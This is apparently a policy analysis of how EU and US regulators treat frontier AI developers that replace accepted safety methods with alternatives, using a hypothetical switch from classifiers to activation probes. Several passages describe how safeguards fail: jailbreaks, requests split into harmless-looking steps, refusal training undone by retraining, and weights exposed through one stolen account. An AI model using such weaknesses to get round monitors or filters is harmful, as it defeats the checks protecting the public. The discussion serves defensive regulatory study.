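# How regulators should respond when frontier AI developers depart from accepted safety methods

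## What is a safe harbour, and what counts as departing from one?

Frontier developers are companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Several governments have begun to regulate these companies. A typical duty is to keep some risk at an acceptable level, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. A company can't be sure what will satisfy a duty like that, but the regulator can remove some of the uncertainty by naming measures it will accept. A safe harbour is a legal assurance that a developer who follows the stated method will count, fully or presumptively, as having met the obligation.

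American federal judges used "safe harbour" only for real refuges for ships until the 1950s, according to Davies (2020), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*. It then became a metaphor for conduct that carries no legal penalty. Davies guesses that courts and agencies created most safe harbours while interpreting vague statutes. Courts have also changed existing ones without Congress's involvement. Congress exempted garment unions from a ban on certain boycotts in 1959. Courts later turned that flat exemption into a sliding scale that depends on evidence, and in 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that it gives a union no protection from its duty to represent its members fairly.

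### Obligation, objective and method

A safety rule can have three layers. The top layer is the obligation, which requires the developer to keep a given risk acceptable. The middle layer is the mitigation objective, which states what a mitigation (any measure that lowers the risk from a model) must achieve, without naming a technique. For example, it might require the model to withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safety training) to some stated degree. The bottom layer is the accepted method, the particular mitigation or process that the safe harbour lists. A developer who meets the same obligation with a different mitigation or process is using an alternative method.

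A developer departs from a safe harbour when it stops using the accepted method, which is the bottom layer. It must still meet the objective and the obligation. A developer that drops the method without adequately replacing it has broken the obligation, which is a simpler matter and calls for ordinary enforcement.

If a mandatory rule required every developer to screen its traffic with a particular filter, a developer that dropped the filter would be in breach however good the replacement, whereas a safe harbour would attach no penalty to dropping it. The University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) gives the example of E-Verify, a federal service that American employers use to check whether a new hire may legally work. An employer who ran the check faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to be ineligible. A worker whom the database misses can still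 prove eligibility another way, such as with a green card.

In practice people often treat everything outside a safe harbour as forbidden. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, attributes this largely to the intermediaries who apply safe harbours, who want to save on monitoring and avoid uncertainty. Her starkest case comes from Texas. In 2004 the state's education agency told school districts that it would not flag their special-education numbers for audit if those pupils made up no more than 8.5% of the student body. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017, after a federal reprimand. A compliance department at an AI company could easily behave as the districts did, keeping the listed filter because it is legally safe, whatever the engineers think of it.

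### How strong the assurance is

What a developer gives up by leaving depends on the legal strength of the safe harbour.

Immunity, the strongest form of safe harbour, removes all liability for a harm if the developer met the conditions. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill would also require the developer to have adhered to its protocol before release. OpenAI backed the bill, but experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and in May 2026 the state senate sent it back to its Assignments committee. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal immunity bill, the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), in June 2025.

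A presumption of conformity is weaker. A developer who follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law unless someone proves otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on the regulator. European Union law gives this effect to standards from bodies it has appointed, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A developer who departs from the standard has to prove compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of the riskiest general-purpose models who follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes this clause in its guide to frontier regulation.

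With an affirmative defence, the developer carries the burden from the start. If the state brings a case, the developer must raise the defence and prove that it followed the listed framework. Texas uses this design, according to *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of American state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer there can follow the AI risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards institute, or another recognised framework.

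The weakest kind of safe harbour is guidance that the regulator merely promises to respect. The Texas audit threshold was such a promise, as was a 1990s US Department of Education policy that is also among the University of Texas School of Law's examples. Under that policy, the department would consider a college's sports programme nondiscriminatory if the proportions of women and men among its athletes were close to those in the student body. A regulator can withdraw such a promise, and a court hearing a private lawsuit may give it little weight.

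Courts also consider industry standards when no statute mentions them. Fryc reports that courts have often accepted compliance as evidence of reasonable care, with exceptions when judges consider punitive damages. One manufacturer that followed industry standards still lost the benefit of compliance because it had resisted safer designs to save money. Staying with an accepted method can therefore also carry some legal risk once the developer knows of a better one.

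These differences affect how regulators should interpret a departure. A developer that gives up immunity loses far more than one that departs from guidance, and presumably has a stronger reason.

### Rules, principles and the place of a safe harbour

People have long argued over whether regulators should name methods at all. Schuett and colleagues describe two extremes. Under rule-based regulation, policymakers specify the required behaviour in advance, for example by capping driving speed at 70 miles per hour or requiring developers to evaluate every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release. Under principle-based regulation, policymakers state an aim, such as "drive at a reasonable speed" or "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". The company then decides how to meet it, and the regulator judges the result case by case.

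Rules let a company know beforehand whether it complies, and an inspector can check easily. But rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date, encourage box-ticking, and give companies little reason to invent better safeguards. Whoever writes them must also already know what the right behaviour is. Principles last longer and leave the choice of technique to the people with the most expertise, but they cost more to enforce, make compliance harder to verify, and leave room for arbitrary decisions.

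For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues advise governments to begin mostly with principles, to have regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers meet them, and to build up expertise urgently. They think the regime should probably become more rule-based as best practices emerge. They allow for rules from the start where the right behaviour is already clear, as with the categories of information that developers should report. On safeguards against misuse, they go further and argue that standards bodies should set objectives and leave the practices to developers, because the most effective techniques will probably change. For example, much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests had relied on training with human ratings of the model's answers, but by 2024 they could point to newer research suggesting that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful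 behaviour might work better.

A safe harbour combines a binding principle with an optional rule, which is meant to give cautious developers certainty while leaving inventive ones free to use other methods. The Texas districts show how little that freedom can be worth in practice. Frontier developers also may not need much certainty. One assumption behind the 2024 advice is that they are few and rich enough to cope with regulatory uncertainty. If that is right, a regulator can list methods sparingly.

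The list of accepted methods will probably start from what developers already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis of legislation up to June 2026, finds that the American state measures that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. The field moves quickly, so a list based on practice at one moment could hold developers to old methods (lock-in).

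### What can replace what

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, sorts the usual measures into five kinds.

| Kind of mitigation | How it lowers risk | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | The developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, or tries to make a trained model forget it | Much of the knowledge also serves medicine and defence; further training, or a document in the prompt, can put it back |
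| Behavioural alignment | Further training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | Jailbreaks get round it; retraining on a few dozen harmful examples can undo it |
| Detection and intervention | Software watches the model's use and blocks, flags or ends a suspicious session | Attackers split a request into harmless-looking steps; strict settings also block innocent users |
| Access control | The developer checks identities, releases in stages and limits what the model itself can touch | Checks burden legitimate researchers and intrude on privacy |
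| Ecosystem support | The developer shares threat information and defensive tools with governments and others | The developer does not control the defences that result |

Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft is a further kind of mitigation, which the report leaves out along with the rest of organisational security.

A developer can swap one method for another of the same kind, and there are several methods for detection alone. The simplest is to prompt an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at scale. Another is a purpose-trained classifier, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak. A linear probe costs even less to run. It is a very simple classifier applied to the model's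 activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. Probes add almost no delay and can sometimes detect harm when the text looks harmless, but they generally need retraining for every new version of the model and may miss cases unlike those they were trained on.

A developer can also swap one kind of measure for another, for example by no longer screening a risky feature and instead offering it only to customers whose identity it has verified. Such a swap is harder to judge because developers use these measures in layers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model with stronger behavioural alignment might need fewer access restrictions. Similarly, a mediocre filter on a well-trained model may leave less risk than an excellent filter on a poorly trained one, so comparing only the filters can mislead. The risk that matters is the one that remains once all the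 measures are in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers to address this risk in a safety case, a structured argument about outcomes rather than adherence to standards.

### Seven developers and two methods

Suppose a country has seven frontier developers, a realistic number given that the current count is roughly five (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Their obligation is to keep the risk that their models help with biological weapons at an acceptable level, and the objective is a stated degree of resistance to jailbreaks. The safe harbour lists method A, a trained classifier that screens what users type and what the model answers. All seven use A at first, then four switch to method B. B could be many things, but in this example it is a set of probes on the model's activations, with no separate classifier.

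If one developer alone had asked to depart from A, the regulator would only have to decide whether the replacement meets the objective in that developer's system, and could leave the list unchanged.

If the four developers had each replaced A with a different method, the regulator would have four such questions. It would also have a hint that something is wrong with A, perhaps its cost or a new attack that defeats it, but no obvious candidate to add to the list.

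In the example, all four companies that departed from A have converged on B. B is now a candidate for the safe harbour, which still describes A, a method only a minority of the companies use. Because the four share a method, one flaw in B could expose all their models at once, just as a flaw in A could once have exposed all seven companies' models.

If the regulator refused B because the list does not include it, the safe harbour would in effect become a mandatory rule. The refusal could also hold four developers to a weaker safeguard, because a classifier that reads only text may miss what a probe would catch if attackers have learnt to make their requests look innocent. B may deserve refusal, but its absence from the list is not evidence of that, since the list may predate it.

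Approving B because most developers use it can also be a mistake. Probes cost less to run than classifiers and slow the model down less, which would attract developers even if probes stopped fewer attacks. Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to lead developers to spend too little on safety, so the four developers that chose probes could have done so to save money just as easily as because they found that probes work better. The Texas school districts also converged on a figure that spared them an audit. Counting users would also not tell the regulator whether A, which three developers still use, still meets the objective.

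## How does the EU code of practice treat developers who use other methods?

The EU's AI Act sets out frontier developers' obligations but leaves most of the methods to a voluntary code of practice. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model and covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply. The code appeared on 10 July 2025 with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers mitigations.

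### A code gives less than a standard

Article 55(2), as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's web page *Article 55*, gives codes and standards different effects. A developer may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. A developer that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet its obligations to the extent that the standard covers them. Developers that follow neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

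Signing the code does not bring a presumption of conformity, though people often say it does. Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, not to codes. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, states among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The developer still bears the burden of proof and uses the code to demonstrate compliance.

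In practice, the code mostly offers a promise about how the European Commission will behave. In a Q&A for developers, the Commission commits to focusing its enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the code, and mentions "increased trust". This is closer to guidance that a regulator promises to respect than to a presumption of compliance. The promise still has some value. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so the Commission would struggle to argue later that a developer who followed it fully had done the wrong things. It could more easily argue that the developer had not really followed it, or that a particular model needed more.

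Under a recital of the original Act, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, the Commission could have strengthened the code by approving it through an implementing act (a legally binding measure) and giving it "general validity" across the Union. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). In the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the new Article 56(6) directs the Commission to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish its assessment of the code's adequacy, but does not mention approval by implementing act. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, and the likeliest reading is that a favourable assessment now counts as approval.

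A developer that departs from the code gives up a promise of lighter treatment, but it would lose more by departing from a harmonised standard.

### Outside the code: Meta and xAI

A developer that has not signed the code must report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. The Commission's Q&A gives the example of a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the code. The analysis might record that the developer evaluates its models much as the code describes, but stores its encryption keys differently and has no board committee for risk. For each difference, the developer would then argue that it still meets the obligation in Article 55.

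This makes the code the standard even for companies that refused to sign it. That is convenient for officials, who can compare every filing with the same text. It works less well for a developer with a very different approach, which will spend much of its filing explaining why it lacks measures it did not think it needed.

The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. That is reasonable, but it creates an incentive similar to the one in Texas, where school districts that stayed under the threshold avoided an audit.

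Meta is the most prominent company to have declined the code. It did so in 2025, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*). It had still not signed just before enforcement began, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. According to Constantin (2026) in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, Meta's obligations under the Act depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, because Article 53 exempts genuinely open models from some documentation requirements.

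The choice probably matters less for safety than that. The open-source exemption does not cover frontier models, as Constantin noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. If Meta is right about Muse Wonder's capabilities, the company probably has Article 55 duties whether or not it releases the weights, and has to show alternative adequate means of complying with all of them. Outsiders are unlikely to see how it does so, since the Act's confidentiality rules cover what a developer submits under Article 55.

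xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission states the consequence on its page about the code: xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means. So a developer can leave the code one chapter at a time, and it loses the benefits only for the chapter it leaves. If it merely wants to replace one safeguard, it can sign the safety chapter and use the flexibility inside it.

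Neither case shows that a better safety method exists. Meta objected to the direction of European regulation, and xAI accepted the safety chapter. Regulators would be wrong to treat either company's absence from parts of the code as a technical judgment on the mitigations it lists.

### Safety mitigations: examples, but no accepted method

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. For the frontier developers among them, what counts as a departure depends on the part of the safety chapter.

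Measure 5.1 covers safety mitigations, the safeguards against misuse of a model and against dangerous behaviour by the model itself. It requires them to be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" from jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model. Developers must also take account of how they release the model. Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of mitigations, including filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The last of the eight is a catch-all for other emerging mitigations.

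The four developers who replaced their classifiers with probes would not have departed from this measure. A classifier that screens text fits the measure's example of monitoring inputs and outputs. Probes fit it less neatly because they work on the model's internal activations, but a mitigation does not need to match an example. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" broadly enough to cover both established practice and more innovative methods.

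The developer must still explain its choice. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a Model Report that describes all its safety mitigations, explains how they fulfil Measure 5.1, and sets out their limitations. Its evaluations must test the mitigations under attack, and the tests must be more thorough the more its case for release depends on those mitigations. Measure 10.1 also requires it to keep track of its reasons for relying on a particular method and give them to the AI Office on request. This duty applies to best practices as well as novel methods, so it also covers the three developers who kept their classifiers.

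Model Reports could also alert officials to a coming switch. Each must describe in general terms any new or materially updated mitigations the developer intends to use for future versions and more advanced models. Developers must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. If four of seven developers planned to adopt probes, the AI Office could find out before all four had done so.

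This freedom leaves developers with little certainty. No signatory can know that a particular filter satisfies Measure 5.1, because the measure sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust". Developers also set much of the standard themselves, because Measure 4.1 leaves each of them to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare across companies. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and in her view nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her point about disclosure is somewhat too strong for signatories,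 who must justify their risk criteria in writing and keep track of "key decisions" for the AI Office. But the public sees much less, and her point about comparison holds. Two developers could install identical probes and disagree about whether the probes are good enough because they had set different criteria.

### Security mitigations: a list with an exit

The code does name methods for security, which mainly means protecting the weights from theft. Appendix 4 contains 25 mitigation objectives and lists measures for each. For example, the measure listed for reducing the risk of social engineering is to filter emails for suspicious attachments, links and other phishing attempts.

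Measure 6.2 permits a signatory to deviate from any of these measures, for example because of how the company is organised or what infrastructure it has, if it implements an alternative that achieves the same objective. Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to justify the alternative in its Model Report. The signatory does not need permission beforehand, but it bears the risk that the AI Office will disagree with its justification.

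Encrypting stored weights is an example of what a justification involves. The objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights "during transport and at rest". The listed measure is to encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip inside an individual computer. Suppose a developer runs its models on thousands of servers and prefers to keep its keys in a few hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that decrypt data for many servers over a network. The developer still encrypts the weights as strongly as the measure requires, so it departs from the measure only in where it keeps the keys.

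The developer can easily show that a thief who steals a disk still gets unreadable data, and that it can cut off a compromised server from one central place. It is harder to justify the method against an attacker who takes over a server, or an employee's account, that has permission to request decryption. Developers can set up a TPM to withhold its key if the computer has started with altered software, and the key on one chip need not open anything elsewhere. A central module, however, may decrypt for anyone who presents valid credentials, so one stolen account could expose every copy of the weights.

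A developer that wrote only that hardware security modules are stronger than TPMs would have missed this. To meet the objective, it might have to check each server's software before the module responds, restrict which accounts can make requests, and set off an alarm when requests look unusual. It could then have a red team (testers who play the attackers) try to get the weights with a stolen account. Appendix 4 lists frequent red-teaming as a way to validate security, so the results could also be evidence for the substitution.

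Under the code, each signatory also sets a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences must withstand. These must include insiders and capable groups that do not work for a state. The glossary describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. They have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company. The developer in the example would need to explain why its key service would not let such a group reach the weights.

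Measure 6.2 requires only that an alternative achieve the objective. It does not strictly require equivalence, which would mean achieving the objective at least as well as the accepted method. Where the objective is to prevent something, as with the stored weights, this is demanding, and even the listed measure might not fully achieve it. But eight of the 25 objectives are only to reduce a risk, and the code does not specify by how much. Almost any precaution with email, for example, reduces the risk of social engineering a little. Because such objectives would otherwise rule out almost nothing, officials will probably have to use the listed measure as a benchmark and ask whether the alternative reduces the risk by about as much.

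### Governance: a small safe harbour inside the code

Commitment 8 deals with who inside the company manages systemic risk, and it contains the chapter's only presumption. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the management of risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The company may divide these as suits its structure. However, the measure is "presumed to be fulfilled" if it adopts a particular arrangement:

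- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and has no responsibility for the business that creates the risk.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board or an independent body.

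Smaller companies can use a lighter version of the arrangement. A developer whose head of research also monitored risk would not qualify for the presumption, because the arrangement separates those jobs. That alone would not breach Measure 8.1, but the developer would have to persuade the AI Office, without the presumption, that it had defined clear responsibilities across the company.

This safe harbour is narrow. It applies only if the developer adopts all four parts of the arrangement and the arrangement suits the risks of its models. Even then, the developer is presumed to have met only Measure 8.1. It would still have to follow the rest of the chapter, and following the whole chapter is not conclusive evidence that it has complied with Article 55.

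The code also left unclear how to apply an arrangement that it spelled out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an October report on how to interpret Commitment 8, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. The checklist should help companies decide what to do first, but it could also make them less willing to try other arrangements if their compliance departments treat it as the only safe answer.

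### Recognition without a procedure

The code anticipates that some alternatives will outperform the methods it describes. Recital (f) covers developers who can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by alternative means that are also more efficient. Under the recital, their innovations should count as advancing the state of the art and as "meriting consideration for wider adoption".

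The recital sets no procedure for that step. It does not specify who should consider a method, how a developer would propose one, what evidence would be needed or how other companies would learn the result. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, and those reviews would be a natural time to add a proven alternative, but the recital does not link the step to them.

Confidentiality makes the gap more serious. Signatories send full Model Reports to the AI Office, but any public summaries omit material that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. If the AI Office were satisfied with the key-storage substitution above, another developer considering the same change might never hear about it. Each company would have to build its justification from scratch, and the AI Office would have to examine the same argument again.

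Oddly, the wording, read literally, also favours an alternative that is equally safe and more efficient over one that is much safer but more expensive, since the latter fails the efficiency condition. The drafters may have had something broader than cost in mind, because just before this the same recital encourages targeted methods that block dangerous uses of a model without unduly reducing its benefits. Nor does the code discourage expensive improvements, since elsewhere it often requires signatories to adopt at least the state of the art. Still, this passage provides no explicit way to recognise a developer that has spent heavily on a safer method.

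### Where things stand in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request information and documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

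On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Non-signatories must comply with Articles 53 and 55, but they have no legal obligation to reproduce the code's chapters by other means. If Mätzler is right about the AI Office's expectations, the voluntary code is already becoming the practical standard for all providers.

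The AI Office has few people to judge alternatives. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its new powers, wants the staff to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. His work will include model testing and evaluation, which require the same expertise as deciding whether one safeguard can replace another.

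By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Both companies have signed the code, so signing has not exempted them from scrutiny over such incidents.

Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help companies apply the code coherently. It would be an obvious place to discuss which substitute methods have worked, to the extent that companies are willing to reveal their defences to competitors.

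There is little official guidance on alternative means. The Q&A's suggestion of a gap analysis appears to be the most specific public advice, and it is unclear whether the AI Office has yet accepted or rejected any developer's alternative. A company that relies on one could remain exposed to fines for years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Signatories must in any case keep detailed descriptions of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

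## Do American laws and bills name accepted methods, and what happens to developers who depart?

American rules for frontier developers rarely name specific mitigations. California and New York require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Texas gives a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised risk management framework. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, but since June 2026 the executive branch has held back some models without publishing its criteria. The bills now before Congress would replace that practice with a legal process. They differ most over who would set the standards.

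### California and New York: developers write the rules they must follow

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, engage with third parties and secure their model weights. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that these commitments are legally binding. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

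California law therefore holds a developer to the method it chose. Suppose one of the seven developers in the earlier example wrote in its framework that a trained classifier screens all user inputs and model outputs. If the developer replaces the classifier with probes without changing the framework, it breaks the law, even if the probes stop more attacks. It can switch legally by amending the framework first, which requires nobody's approval.

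If the developer had promised only "safeguards that resist jailbreaks", it could have switched without changing the document. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, which makes the frameworks less useful to anyone who wants to know what protects a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53, but Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detailed frameworks. That should make it harder for developers to use general wording to avoid disclosing a change of method.

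California law does less to stop a developer from amending its framework to adopt a weaker method. But a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can violate the law, so a developer would risk breaking it by claiming its probes were as good as the old classifier when its own tests showed otherwise. Its engineers might reveal this, and California law protects employees from retaliation if they report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation.

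California could also learn of a weak replacement safeguard from the summaries that large developers send to its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Otherwise, it would learn from incident reports, and the safeguard may already have failed by then. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours.

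The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

### When the industry consensus moves

California and New York both refer to outside standards, but only lightly. Fryc reports that California requires developers to state how far, if at all, they draw on national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York asks developers how they "handle" such standards.

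These are duties to disclose, so if four of the seven developers adopt probes and the consensus follows them, the three that still use classifiers break no rule as long as they describe their practice accurately. Readers can then see that those three have not adopted the newer method. The reference to consensus stays current without any action by the legislature, but nobody is responsible for deciding when a practice has become the consensus, or whether four companies out of seven are enough. According to Fryc, most of the bills that cite outside standards don't specify which ones qualify. New York's S 1169, a bill on automated decision-making, is an exception because it would let the state attorney general designate them.

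A similar reference has more force in bills that would make developers build outside standards into their frameworks. Fryc counts Illinois's SB 3312 and HB 4799 among these, both pending at the time of the survey. Under a strict version of such a rule, a developer could fall out of compliance without changing anything, because its competitors had moved to probes. The first developer to adopt probes could also have fallen out of compliance, by leaving the consensus before the others followed. Some of the bills only require developers to consider the standards, which is safer for both because a developer that examined the common practice and rejected it for good reasons could still comply.

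The two Illinois bills would also require the state to consider the same outside standards when it later amends them or issues regulations under them, so its revisions would tend to follow the industry too.

### Texas and the liability bills: a defence for recognised practice

The affirmative defence in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) covers NIST's framework and others that are "nationally or internationally recognized". NIST's framework describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks but doesn't prescribe a particular filter, so a developer could move from classifiers to probes and keep the defence. The developer would need to prove that it had put the probes through the same process as any other safeguard, with records of what could go wrong, how well the probes performed in tests and who monitored them after release.

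A developer that replaced the process itself, for example by dropping NIST's framework for its own method built around safety cases, would have a harder time. The new method might be more rigorous, but a company can't make its own method nationally recognised, so it would lose the defence. It could still win the case, because the state would have to prove a violation.

Washington's HB 2157, another bill on automated decisions, has a better test for alternatives. According to Fryc, it would give companies that deploy AI systems a rebuttable presumption of compliance if they follow NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or another standard of similar rigour. A little-known framework could therefore qualify if it was rigorous enough. But someone would have to judge that, and a company couldn't be sure of the outcome until a dispute arose.

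The 2026 liability bills go further than Texas because they would protect developers from private product-liability suits. Fryc names Illinois's SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland's HB 712 and Vermont's H 792, all pending at the time of the survey. To qualify, a developer would have to test, evaluate and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices". It would also have to send the state attorney general a data sheet covering four matters:

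- the system's intended uses
- the data that trained it
- the foreseeable risks and the steps taken to manage them
- the results of red-teaming and the steps taken in response

The steps a developer takes against foreseeable risks must themselves be consistent with industry best practices, which is hard to show for a new method. The first developer to adopt probes could probably show that its testing followed best practice, for example by hiring the usual red teams and giving them the usual amount of time. It would struggle to show the same of the probes, because no competitor yet used them. Its best argument would be that best practice means comparing safeguards and choosing the strongest, whatever other developers do. A court might accept that, but the fourth company to switch would have an easier case, because it could point to the other three. Bills like these therefore give less protection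 to the developer that takes the technical risk of going first than to those that copy it.

The Illinois immunity bill, SB3444, would avoid this problem by protecting a developer that followed its own published protocol, but this would let the developer choose the standard as well as the method.

Legislators can also remove a defence of this kind. Colorado's original AI Act required companies deploying AI to follow a recognised framework and gave them a defence for doing so. A state working group then proposed a revision that removed the references to outside standards. Under that revision, a company that had organised its compliance around NIST's framework to qualify for the defence would get no legal credit for it.

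### Federal restrictions without published criteria

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the resulting system as licensing in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

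Without published criteria, a developer has no safe harbour to rely on or depart from, whereas the Texas school districts knew what figure would keep auditors away. The developer can't tell whether its classifier helped persuade officials to allow the last release, or whether adding probes to its next model will delay that model's release. The cautious choice is therefore to change as little as possible between versions.

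If officials object to a model, they may tell the developer why in private, but its competitors won't hear the reasons. Each company would have to work out separately which safeguards the government accepts, and outsiders couldn't check whether it had treated two companies alike.

The government has good reasons to keep some of the criteria secret. A published test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could show attackers which questions the safeguards cover. But the government could publish its mitigation objectives and its procedure while keeping the test questions secret. A developer would then know what a replacement had to achieve and whom to ask about it.

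*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the White House doesn't give the auditors a standard to audit against, they will probably use each developer's own framework or their own view of good practice. A few audit firms could then decide which methods count as accepted, though no one gave them that job.

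### The original FRONTIER Act: justify the change afterwards

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised the bill. The original is still worth examining because it sets out what a developer must do when it changes a mitigation.

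Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them at least once a year. Each framework would have to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices for mitigating risk, but the bill lists no mitigations.

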